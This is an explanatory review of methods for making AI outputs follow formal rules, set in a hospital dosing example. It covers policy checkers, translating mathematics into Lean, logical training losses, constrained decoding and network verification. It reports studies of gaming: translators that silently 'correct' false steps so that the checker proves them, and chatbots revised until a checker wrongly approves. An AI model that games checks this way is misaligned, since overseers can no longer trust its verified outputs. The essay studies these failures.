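Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that ARc made with one translation, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. With one translation, ARc approved 4.8 percent of the bad answers. If the three translations failed independently, ARc would have approved about 1 in 9,000 bad answers, but it approved 1 in 56. The models that produce the translations evidently share some mistakes, and a wrong rule in the policy model affects all three translations equally.

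Nearly everyone who wrote the paper works for Amazon. The modified test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly. An and colleagues caution that their edited answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots actually make.

### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

Correcting the policy model improved both precision and recall, which adding translations did not do. In a case study, An and colleagues translated the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and tested the result on 62 statements and answers, of which 44 were right. Without vetting, ARc approved 11 right answers and 2 wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 right answers and no wrong ones. Because the test included only 18 wrong answers, this result is consistent with ARc approving as many as 15 percent of wrong answers. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while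 vetting.

One correction concerned an exception. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, but later grants refunds to people whom the airline refused to board. ARc had translated these as two unconditional rules. For a passenger who was denied boarding, the first rule forbade a refund and the second required one, so ARc returned Impossible and listed both rules. An expert could then add the exception to the first rule. The policy also offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to passengers who waited and flew anyway. The reviewers had to decide what that sentence meant before they could translate it.

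Vetting a translation gets harder as the source document gets longer. ARc turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At five minutes a rule, one reader would need about three weeks of full-time work to check them, and reading the rules one at a time can miss how they interact. An and colleagues add that tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions are difficult to translate without human help.

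ARc can also send its verdict back to the chatbot, which revises the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers ARc judged Valid from 9 to 46 percent. Feedback worked best on Invalid and Satisfiable answers, because the solver can supply the rules they break or the condition they omit. It never fixed an Impossible answer, where the problem is often in the rules themselves. Because ARc made these judgments itself, the 46 percent doesn't show how many revised answers were right. A model that keeps revising until a checker approves may end up with a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly accepts.

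ARc was less likely than language-model judges to approve answers to unanswerable questions after repeated revision. Of the 14 test questions that can't be answered from the source documents, ARc had approved answers to 1 after up to ten revisions. A panel of three language-model judges had approved answers to 9, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, judging alone, had approved answers to all 14.

### Well-formed statements with the wrong meaning

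Mathematics is well suited to measuring translation errors, since the original statements are usually precise and Lean can settle many questions about the translation. Lean first checks whether a statement compiles, meaning that it is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often statements that compile are also faithful to the original. They had several systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

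The gap was widest for an agent that used GPT-5.2, could look things up and could see Lean's error messages. It produced statements that compiled for 87.2 percent of the textbook claims, but the judges accepted only 57.7 percent. To find out how much of the gap came from the judges' mistakes, Zhang and colleagues had three mathematically trained reviewers examine all 67 rejected translations without seeing the judges' grades. By majority vote, the reviewers found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. In a separate sample of accepted translations, an expert agreed with the judges on about 96 percent. Together, these results suggest that the agent translated roughly 61 percent of the claims faithfully.

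Some of the errors are hard to see. One textbook claim is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent's translation looks almost the same. But Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so that the operation always returns something. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the translation is false. The original claim is true because it assumes that the matrices have inverses.

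Error messages from Lean made the agent much better at writing statements that compile, but only somewhat better at writing statements with the right meaning. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but had the wrong meaning, according to the judges, rose from 9 to 76. When the agent had access to Lean's messages, the judges accepted 83 percent of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5 percent of those that took 19 or more. A designer could use the number of repairs as a simple warning and send any formula that needed many of them to a person.

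The choice of formal language also matters. In *ITPEval* (2026), five models translated 100 competition theorems into the languages of four proof assistants. Across all models, about 11 percent of the Lean translations passed the checker, compared with 33 percent for Rocq. A translation that passed could still express a weaker theorem than the original.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous error, which they call silent correction, in which the translator repairs a mistake that the checker was supposed to catch. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and had GPT-5.2 make each one false with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a proving program then tried to prove or refute every translation. If the program proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed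 the step's meaning.

In one example, x satisfies 3^x = 5, and changing 45 to 51 makes a correct step false. Kimina, a specialised translator, correctly treated x as a real number when given the original step, but declared it a natural number when given the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. An impossible premise implies anything, including the false claim, so Lean accepts the proof. A prescription checker with this fault might translate a dangerous 500 mg in a draft as a sensible 50 mg and approve the draft.

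All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also silently corrected errors most often on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training these systems to produce statements that Lean can prove. The four general models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, did this much less often. They are also far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of specialised training.

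A bad score on this test is strong evidence of unfaithful translation, but a good score is only weak evidence of faithful translation, because a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1, which would discard the content of each step.

### Translating back again

Legal and medical rules rarely come with a correct formula to check a translation against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried a way to check translations without one. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and then translates that English into logic again. An SMT solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a case where one is true and the other false. If there is none, at least the first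 formula's meaning was preserved when it was translated into English and back.

They applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Claude Opus 4.6 did all the translation, and the two formulas matched for 45 percent of the traffic rules and 62 percent of the hunting and fishing rules. When they didn't match, a model judged which of the three translations had gone wrong and redid it along with any later steps, up to three times. The match rates then rose to 85 percent for traffic and 86 percent for hunting and fishing.

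Part of that rise doesn't come from better formulas. If the model redoes only the second or third translation, the repair removes a false alarm, which is useful, but leaves the first formula unchanged. The model's judgment about which step failed can also be unreliable. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83 percent of attempts on the traffic rules, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first and stop at the first fault. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, matches reached 91 percent for traffic and 95 percent for wildlife.

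Two formulas can match and both be wrong. If the first formula leaves out the dialysis exception, so will the English version made from it and the second formula made from that English, and the solver will confirm that the two formulas are equivalent. To look for such cases, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all their experiments, it judged the rule and its back-translation unrelated or contradictory for 16 percent of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29 percent of those that failed. These percentages are rough because the small model is error-prone on legal text, but passing the test clearly leaves considerable doubt about a translation. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using the results in medical devices or other safety-critical systems without review by an expert in formal methods.

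The rules that none of the repair methods could fix had recognizable features. Some needed a concept that the formal vocabulary lacked. Others nested "and" and "or" in ways that the two translations grouped differently, or had a numerical limit that depended on another quantity. The round trip sometimes reversed the meaning of exceptions. Hospital rules have all of these features, so a hospital could send rules with any of them straight to a human reviewer.

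A person can help most where two plausible translations disagree. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) work with short specifications of program code. They find a concrete case that the two formulas treat differently and ask the programmer what should happen. A doctor who can't read SMT-LIB could still say whether a patient with a filtration rate of exactly 30 should get the full dose.

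### Whether stronger models make fewer errors

Stronger models almost certainly translate textbook mathematics better. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models released after GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. Their statements compiled for 94 and 96 percent of the textbook claims, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83 percent from each model, compared with only 21 percent of its own under the same conditions.

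Even the remaining rejections were mostly the judge's fault. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations, with Lean to help, and classified only 4 as translation errors. A simple formula explains why this happens as translators improve. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

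e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If an automatic judge rejects 10 percent of correct translations and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how often the translator is wrong. That share is 79 percent when the translator is wrong 30 percent of the time, but only 8 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time, so most of the judge's rejections are then false alarms.

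The 4 errors are a minimum, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If 4 percent of those were wrong, as in the expert's sample of the older agent's work, each new model would have about 8 more errors. The textbooks are also public and may have been in the models' training data. In addition, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work. To find the true error rate, experts would have to check accepted translations of unpublished statements. They would have to check about 300 and find no errors to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent are wrong.

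Judgments of this kind take experts a long time. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical translations that four graduate-level experts took about eight person-months to label. Some items have no right answer without further context, because the text can be read in two ways and the formula is faithful to only one.

There is much less evidence about policies. An and colleagues expect ARc to improve as language models do. This is plausible, but they don't compare successive generations of translators. A convincing comparison would keep one vetted policy model fixed, change only the models that translate the answers, and use mistakes that real chatbots have made. Experts would check every approval. If wrong approvals fell from 1 in 18 to 1 in 180, a thousand approvals would be enough to show it, since about 6 would be wrong instead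 of about 56. Recall would also have to hold steady or rise, because otherwise the improvement might come only from approving fewer answers.

If the airline never decided what its sentence about five-hour delays covers, no model can work that out from the sentence. At most, a translator can flag the gap and request a decision. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by translating less. Its pharmacists and an engineer can write the dosing rule as a formula once and check it by hand, and its order form can record the drug, dose and kidney value in separate fields. Then no language model has to translate anything when a doctor places an order. This works for prescriptions because they fit on a form, but it doesn't work for a chatbot's free-form advice to a patient.

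## Can logical rules be built into training and text generation?

Checking a finished answer requires translating it into logic, and free text often translates badly. Designers can avoid this step by training the network to follow a rule, or by having software remove forbidden choices while the network is producing its output.

### One rule, three truth values

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a differentiable logic as a language for writing rules plus a translation of each rule into a loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Several translations exist, and they differ even for simple rules. Suppose again that a network gives "severe kidney impairment" a probability of s = 0.9 and "full dose suitable" a probability of f = 0.2, and that the rule forbids both from being true.

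| Translation | Truth value of the rule | Result | Slope for s | Slope for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent probabilities | 1 − s × f | 0.82 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz implication | min(1, 2 − s − f) | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum | max(1 − s, 1 − f) | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

The probability formula gives the chance that the two statements are not both true. The other two formulas come from fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth instead of probabilities. Both express the rule as "if a, then b", where a is severe impairment (0.9) and b is "full dose not suitable" (0.8). Łukasiewicz implication is min(1, 1 − a + b). The maximum formula is max(1 − a, b), which means "a is false or b is true".

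The slopes show how fast the truth value falls as s or f rises, and training changes each output in proportion to its slope. With the maximum formula, training lowers only f. With Łukasiewicz implication, it lowers both equally but stops once s + f falls to 1. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore count as fully satisfying the rule, although independent events with those probabilities would occur together a quarter of the time. With the probability formula, training mostly lowers f here, as a doctor would want. But if the network gave s = 0.6 and f = 0.9, the slopes would be −0.9 for s and −0.6 for f, and training would push harder towards "the kidneys are fine" than towards "reduce the dose".

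No translation has every desirable property. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, cite a 2020 theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas about ways of combining two statements with "and". Ideally, the grouping of statements would not matter, repeating a statement would change nothing, and an improvement in either statement would always improve the result. The theorem shows that no formula on real numbers can do all three. Adding two penalties counts a repeated statement twice, while taking the larger penalty ignores any progress on the smaller one. Flinkow and colleagues combine penalties a and b as

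(1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

which approaches the larger penalty as p grows but still responds to both. Repeating a statement adds (ln 2)/p to its penalty, so the error is small when p is large. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which differentiable logic is best for training.

### Four ways to use the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability formula. They add up the probabilities of all the assignments of true and false that satisfy the rule, and take the negative logarithm:

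semantic loss = −ln Σ P(assignment)

In the dosing example the sum is 0.82, so the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning does not change the loss. Fuzzy logic lacks this property. When Xu and colleagues wrote "exactly one class is correct" in fuzzy logic, one wording gave a truth value of 1 regardless of the network's output, so the network could learn nothing from it.

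The sum can take a lot of computation, because a rule about 30 yes-or-no facts has up to a billion assignments. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule in advance into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts. The circuit computes the loss and its gradients in time proportional to its size, but for some rules the circuit is too large to build.

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) introduced DL2, which works with comparisons between numbers. The loss for "x ≤ y" is max(x − y, 0). DL2 adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so the total is zero exactly when the rule holds. The dosing rule becomes "r ≥ 30 or d ≤ 50". If the kidney value r is 27 and the network outputs a dose d of 80 mg, the loss is 3 × 30 = 90. For a patient with a kidney value of 29.9, the same overdose gives a loss of only 0.1 × 30 = 3, although the danger is almost the same.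 An engineer can avoid this by applying the dose limit directly to every patient whose recorded value is below 30.

DL2 can also search near each training example for inputs that break the rule, and train on those. Each pass through the training data then takes about ten times as long, compared with about twice as long for rules that concern only the training examples.

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, handle statements about whole groups, such as "no patient with severe impairment gets the full dose". Neural networks supply a degree of truth for each patient, fuzzy logic combines the parts of the rule, and a kind of average replaces "all". One common choice for n patients with truth values a₁ to aₙ is

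1 − √(((1 − a₁)² + … + (1 − aₙ)²) / n)

If 99 patients score 1 and one scores 0, the statement about all of them gets a truth value of 0.9, although in ordinary logic it is false. Each calculation takes little compute, but a rule about pairs of drugs has to cover every pair, or about a million pairs for 1,000 drugs.

DeepProbLog (2018), by Robin Manhaeve and colleagues, puts a network's probabilities into a logic program. For each question, it finds every way to prove the answer and calculates their combined probability, which would be 0.82 for the dosing rule. In its best-known demonstration, the network trains on pairs of handwritten digit images labelled only with their sum. A sum of 1 can come from 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, and training raises the probability of these readings. The network learns to recognize digits without labels for individual digits. But the number of possible proofs grows quickly.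 For example, two four-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, can add up to 9,999 in 10,000 ways.

### Why a low training loss is not a guarantee

For a single patient, the semantic loss is −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network gives to the forbidden combination, so q is never greater than the loss. A low average loss can still hide a high q for one patient. If the average is 0.0003 over 10,000 training patients, the losses add up to 3, and a single patient could account for all of it, with a q of about 95 percent. The average also puts no limit on the loss for a patient outside the training data.

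In experiments, semantic loss greatly increases how often a network's outputs follow logical rules, but many outputs still break them. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find shortest paths through a four-by-four grid from which they had removed some connections. Without semantic loss, only 7 percent of its outputs on new grids were valid paths. With it, 70 percent were valid, but only 28.5 percent of all outputs were the right path.

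The same experiments also partly support the case for scaling. When only 100 images of handwritten digits had labels, the rule that each image has exactly one label raised accuracy from 78 to 98 percent. When all the training images had labels, accuracy was about 99.4 percent with or without the rule. Adding a simple rule to the loss may therefore help little when a designer has plenty of correct examples.

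Training a network to follow rules can also reduce its accuracy. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of clothing, with a rule that small changes to an image should cause only limited changes in the output. The share of cases that followed the rule rose from 0 to 98.6 percent, but classification accuracy fell from 93 to 81 percent. After the same kind of training with a rule about images blended from two others, only 53 percent of cases followed the rule.

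Flinkow and colleagues went beyond testing by using a program that tries to prove that a rule holds for every image within a small distance of a test image. For networks trained on handwritten digits with the group's own logic, the program proved the rule for an average of 46 percent of test images, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The figure was at most 10 percent with DL2 and 0 with the fuzzy logics or no rule. An easier rule allowed the network to confuse a shoe with another kind of footwear but not with other clothing. The program proved it for 97 percent of images with the new logic and 31 percent with DL2. The choice of differentiable logic matters, but even with the best one, more than half of the digit images had no proof on average.

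*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) adds that the rule is no longer available once training ends, so the finished network cannot use it to check a prediction.

### Layers that remove forbidden combinations

A final layer can enforce the rule permanently. It calculates the probability of every combination, sets the probabilities of forbidden combinations to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which is 0.82 here.

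| Combination | Network | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment, full dose | 0.18 | 0 |
| Severe impairment, no full dose | 0.72 | 0.878 |
| No severe impairment, full dose | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| No severe impairment, no full dose | 0.08 | 0.098 |

The Semantic Probabilistic Layer, which Kareem Ahmed and colleagues published in 2022, uses the same kind of circuit as semantic loss to do this without listing every combination. Unlike semantic loss, it has to run the circuit for each prediction, but its output obeys the rule for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training.

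But the rule applies to the network's own description of the patient. If the network fails to detect the impairment and outputs "not severe, full dose", the layer accepts the output because the rule allows that combination. The patient then gets an overdose even though the formal guarantee still holds.

The layer can make a correct reading worse. Suppose again that the network gives severe impairment a probability of 0.6 and the full dose 0.9. The forbidden combination of the two has a probability of 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for the others. Dividing by 0.46 raises the probability of "not severe, full dose" from 36 to 78 percent and lowers that of severe impairment from 60 to 13 percent, so the layer removes the contradiction by largely discarding the warning. A hospital can prevent this by taking the kidney value from the laboratory record. If the record shows 27, the layer excludes the full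 dose whatever the network predicts, and the guarantee then depends on the laboratory rather than on the network's reading.

### Obeying the rule with the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy the rule "if the impairment is severe, do not give the full dose" by almost never classifying an impairment as severe. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) presents a loss designed to discourage this shortcut, though the method still relies on people to write good formulas.

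Other shortcuts are harder to notice because the final answers are correct. A system might be designed to withhold drug D if a patient has severe kidney impairment or an allergy to the drug. Its training data includes the notes and the right decision, but no labels for the two conditions. The system could mistake each condition for the other and still make the right decision each time. If the hospital later permits the drug for kidney patients on dialysis, the system would give it to allergic patients on dialysis and refuse it to the patients the exception was meant for.

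Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed such reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). In one example, a self-driving car confuses pedestrians with red lights. This causes no mistakes while both mean "stop", but an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights could fatally hit pedestrians.

More examples of the same kind do not help, because the swapped concepts fit them equally well, but examples of a different kind can. A network trained only on the fact that a picture of a 2 and a picture of a 3 add up to 5 might read them as 1 and 4. If it also learns that two pictures of a 2 add up to 4, it has to read each as 2, and therefore the other digit as 3. Designers can also label some of the concepts directly. In a hospital, labelling a few hundred notes for kidney impairment and allergy would expose the swap. Another option is to train several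 networks and treat a concept as doubtful when they interpret it differently.

### Masking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding applies the idea of a hard layer to a language model one token at a time. At each step, it gives zero probability to any token that could not lead to a permitted text. Checking every token at every step would be slow with vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so tools such as Outlines and XGrammar do much of this work before generation starts. For a simple pattern, they can list the allowed tokens for every position in the pattern ahead of time.

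A grammar guarantees only the form of the text, but a type checker can also guarantee some properties of a program. If the program declares the dose as a number, the checker blocks any token that would make the program use it as text, though a program that passes every type check can still calculate the wrong dose. Niels Mündler and colleagues tested this method on the programming language TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). The method cut compilation errors by more than half and produced more programs that worked correctly, including with models of more than 30 billion parameters.

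Rules about the whole text are harder to apply while it is being generated from left to right. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) gives the example of a program that has not yet cleaned a user's input but may still do so a few lines later, so it is unclear whether the mask should be applied.

Masking can also distort the model's choices. Suppose an order has to begin with "give" or "hold", and the model assigns them 60 and 40 percent. After "give", it puts 90 percent on 100 mg, which the form forbids, and 10 percent on permitted doses. After "hold", it puts 90 percent on permitted reasons. Permitted orders that begin with "give" therefore have a total probability of 6 percent, and those that begin with "hold" have 36 percent, a ratio of 86 to 14 in favour of "hold". But because the mask allows the word "give", the model still chooses it 60 percent of the time. The mask then rules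 out 100 mg, which forces a permitted dose to which the model had assigned a low probability. Kanghee Park and colleagues described this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) and proposed a method that learns from earlier samples which beginnings tend to lead to forbidden endings. A hospital could also let the model write whole orders and discard those that don't fit the form. This would take about 2.4 attempts per order in this example, but might take millions for a strict format.

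Strict formats can also reduce accuracy by leaving the model no room to work through a problem. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that format restrictions often hurt reasoning. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasons when it had to produce structured data, so the reasons could not inform the answer. A fairly easy fix is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the formal parts of the output. CRANE (2025), a system by Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues that does this, scored up to 10 percentage points higher than the alternatives on tests of symbolic reasoning.

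Constrained decoding already works with the largest commercial models. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that with training alone, a version of GPT-4o followed complicated data formats in 93 percent of the company's tests, and that adding masking raised this to 100 percent. The company also warned that values in a correctly formatted answer could still be wrong.

### Logical losses for language models

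Semantic loss is hard to apply to free text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible texts of ten tokens, and the probability of each token depends on those before it, so the simple product formula fails. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) describes an approximation of the loss for such models and applies it to reducing toxic language.

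In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) avoided the problem by using only yes-or-no questions. They asked a model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?", took the probability of "yes" as its belief, and used semantic loss to penalize beliefs that broke given rules. Their main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. In the table, implication is how often a model that accepts a statement also accepts what follows from it, and negation is how often it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

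| Model | Implication | Negation | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, untrained on the rules | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, untrained on the rules | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, ordinary training on the facts | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, logical loss for implication only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7B, logical loss for both | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small model trained on both rules beat one ten times its size, which is a good result for neurosymbolic training. But a designer who forgets a rule could make the model worse at what that rule would have covered. When trained on implication alone, the model became nearly perfect at implication but gave almost every statement the same answer as its negation. Even with both rules, it contradicted itself on 18 percent of negations.

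The method takes little compute at this scale. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds, and at test time the trained model needed about a third less time than a system that called an external solver. But Calanzone and colleagues assume that the model's beliefs are independent given its internal state, which they acknowledge can bias what the model learns. On facts from another collection, the average score rose only from 0.53 to 0.65, and the two measures that test reasoning backwards from a false conclusion both fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

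*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026, "*Position*" for short) explains that such contradictions survive ordinary training because most training scores each answer separately, so a model gets no extra penalty for saying "yes" to two statements that cannot both be true. The paper argues that developers should train on relations between answers. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) applies a related idea to a separate verifier, which reads a model's internal state and learns to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

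The newest experiment, *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), introduces LoGIST, which trains models to answer consistently when the same logic is worded differently. Its developers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on "if … then" problems and tested it on problems rewritten in equivalent forms, such as double negatives. LoGIST reduced the average share of inconsistent answers from about 36 to 20 percent with GRPO and from 31 to 15 percent with PPO, both reinforcement learning methods. But supervised training without LoGIST already had a rate of 20 percent, which LoGIST lowered to 16, so some of the larger gains may come from repairing a weakness of the reinforcement learning baselines.

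Commercial models do well on a similar test without special retraining. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was consistent across all versions of a question 96.9 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but was consistent for only 86.6 percent of them, which shows that a highly accurate model can still contradict itself. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, switching on reasoning raised consistency from 60.3 to 85.4 percent. The tests differ too much from LoGIST's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that general training in reasoning can remove many contradictions without a logical loss.

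Ordinary fine-tuning has done much worse on rules about numbers. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) describes training language models to solve power-grid problems whose answers must respect physical limits. Training made the answers better formatted and closer to the right numbers, but the models still satisfied only about 55 to 60 percent of the constraints. A grammar would also have fixed the format, but it would not have made the answers respect the physical limits any better.

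### What would change the verdict

Among these methods, only constrained decoding has a public record at frontier scale. The largest language model in the experiments with logical losses has 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. Companies may use similar losses privately, but they have published no comparable results. For now, a hospital has good reason to use masks for the format of an order and hard limits for values it can read from reliable records. A logical loss can at most make errors rarer in a small model with few labelled examples.

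A stronger case for logical losses would require comparing two frontier-size models trained with the same total computation, differing only in whether their training included a logical loss. Researchers would test both on rules and wordings that neither had seen. If the ordinary model broke the rules in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the other in 1 of every 10,000, a test of 100,000 answers would show about 100 violations compared with 10. If the advantage also held or grew across several model sizes, developers of safety-critical systems should adopt the method, though they would still need a separate check for anything that required a guarantee. If the two models broke the rules equally often, general training would have made the logical loss unnecessary.

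## Can a network in a control system be proved safe or kept safe?

A dose limit protects a patient only if it is enforced before the pump acts. In a car or an aircraft, a safety limit must be enforced within a fraction of a second. To guarantee that a network that brakes, steers or doses is safe, engineers can try to prove that it never produces a dangerous output. They can also leave the network unproved and let a small, proved component overrule it.

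### Bounding the output of a tiny network

A verification problem for a network f needs a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

For a braking controller, X might be every combination of speed and distance at which a car is too close to an obstacle, and Y might be every output that applies the brakes. X contains infinitely many points, so a verifier has to check whole regions at once.

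Take a network with two inputs whose hidden units use ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the ReLU of x₂ − x₁. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which does not prove the specification. The bound is too high because both terms could equal 1 only if each input were larger than the other.

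Splitting the problem removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. The specification therefore holds for every input.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound that is quick to compute and splits the problem only if that bound is too loose. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes splits like the one above, on the sign of a ReLU's input, so that the ReLU is a straight line in each half. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a verifier can also cut the input region into smaller pieces, because bounds are tighter on small regions. The verifier stops when it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the specification.

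Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Dividing up the input ranges works well when there are five inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would produce 2^3072 pieces.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If z is x₁ − x₂, the two terms of y add up to at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, because z cancels out, and this gives the exact answer without any split. In deeper networks the lines fit less well and the gaps add up from layer to layer, so α,β-CROWN still has to split, but it can bound many pieces at once on a graphics processor. Marabou, another well-known verifier, builds on SMT solving and succeeds Reluplex, a 2017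 program.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Reluplex became known through its use on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

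Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered this insufficient for a network because it could still give bad advice between the tested points. They extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs directly. Their program tentatively violates a ReLU's equation, repairs it later, and splits into cases only on ReLUs it has repaired several times. After it had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the cases for all the others.

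| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each rule | all proofs |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | timeout |

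The proofs for the first rule took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Katz and colleagues also tested five existing solvers on eight simpler problems from the same networks. Reluplex solved all eight, while none of the existing solvers solved more than three within four hours per problem.

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that has just been told to turn may be told to turn again even when the intruder is far away. The engineers learned from the counterexamples that their rule was stricter than necessary. Katz and colleagues also warned that their program used rounded arithmetic, so it did not strictly guarantee soundness. The proofs cover only the advice, not whether an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft fly.

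### The 2026 verification contest

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 main-track problems. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94 percent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds.

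Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. General models can evidently help build verifiers, which supports the scaling camp's view of what these models can do. But the finished verifier is a separate program that analyzes regions of inputs.

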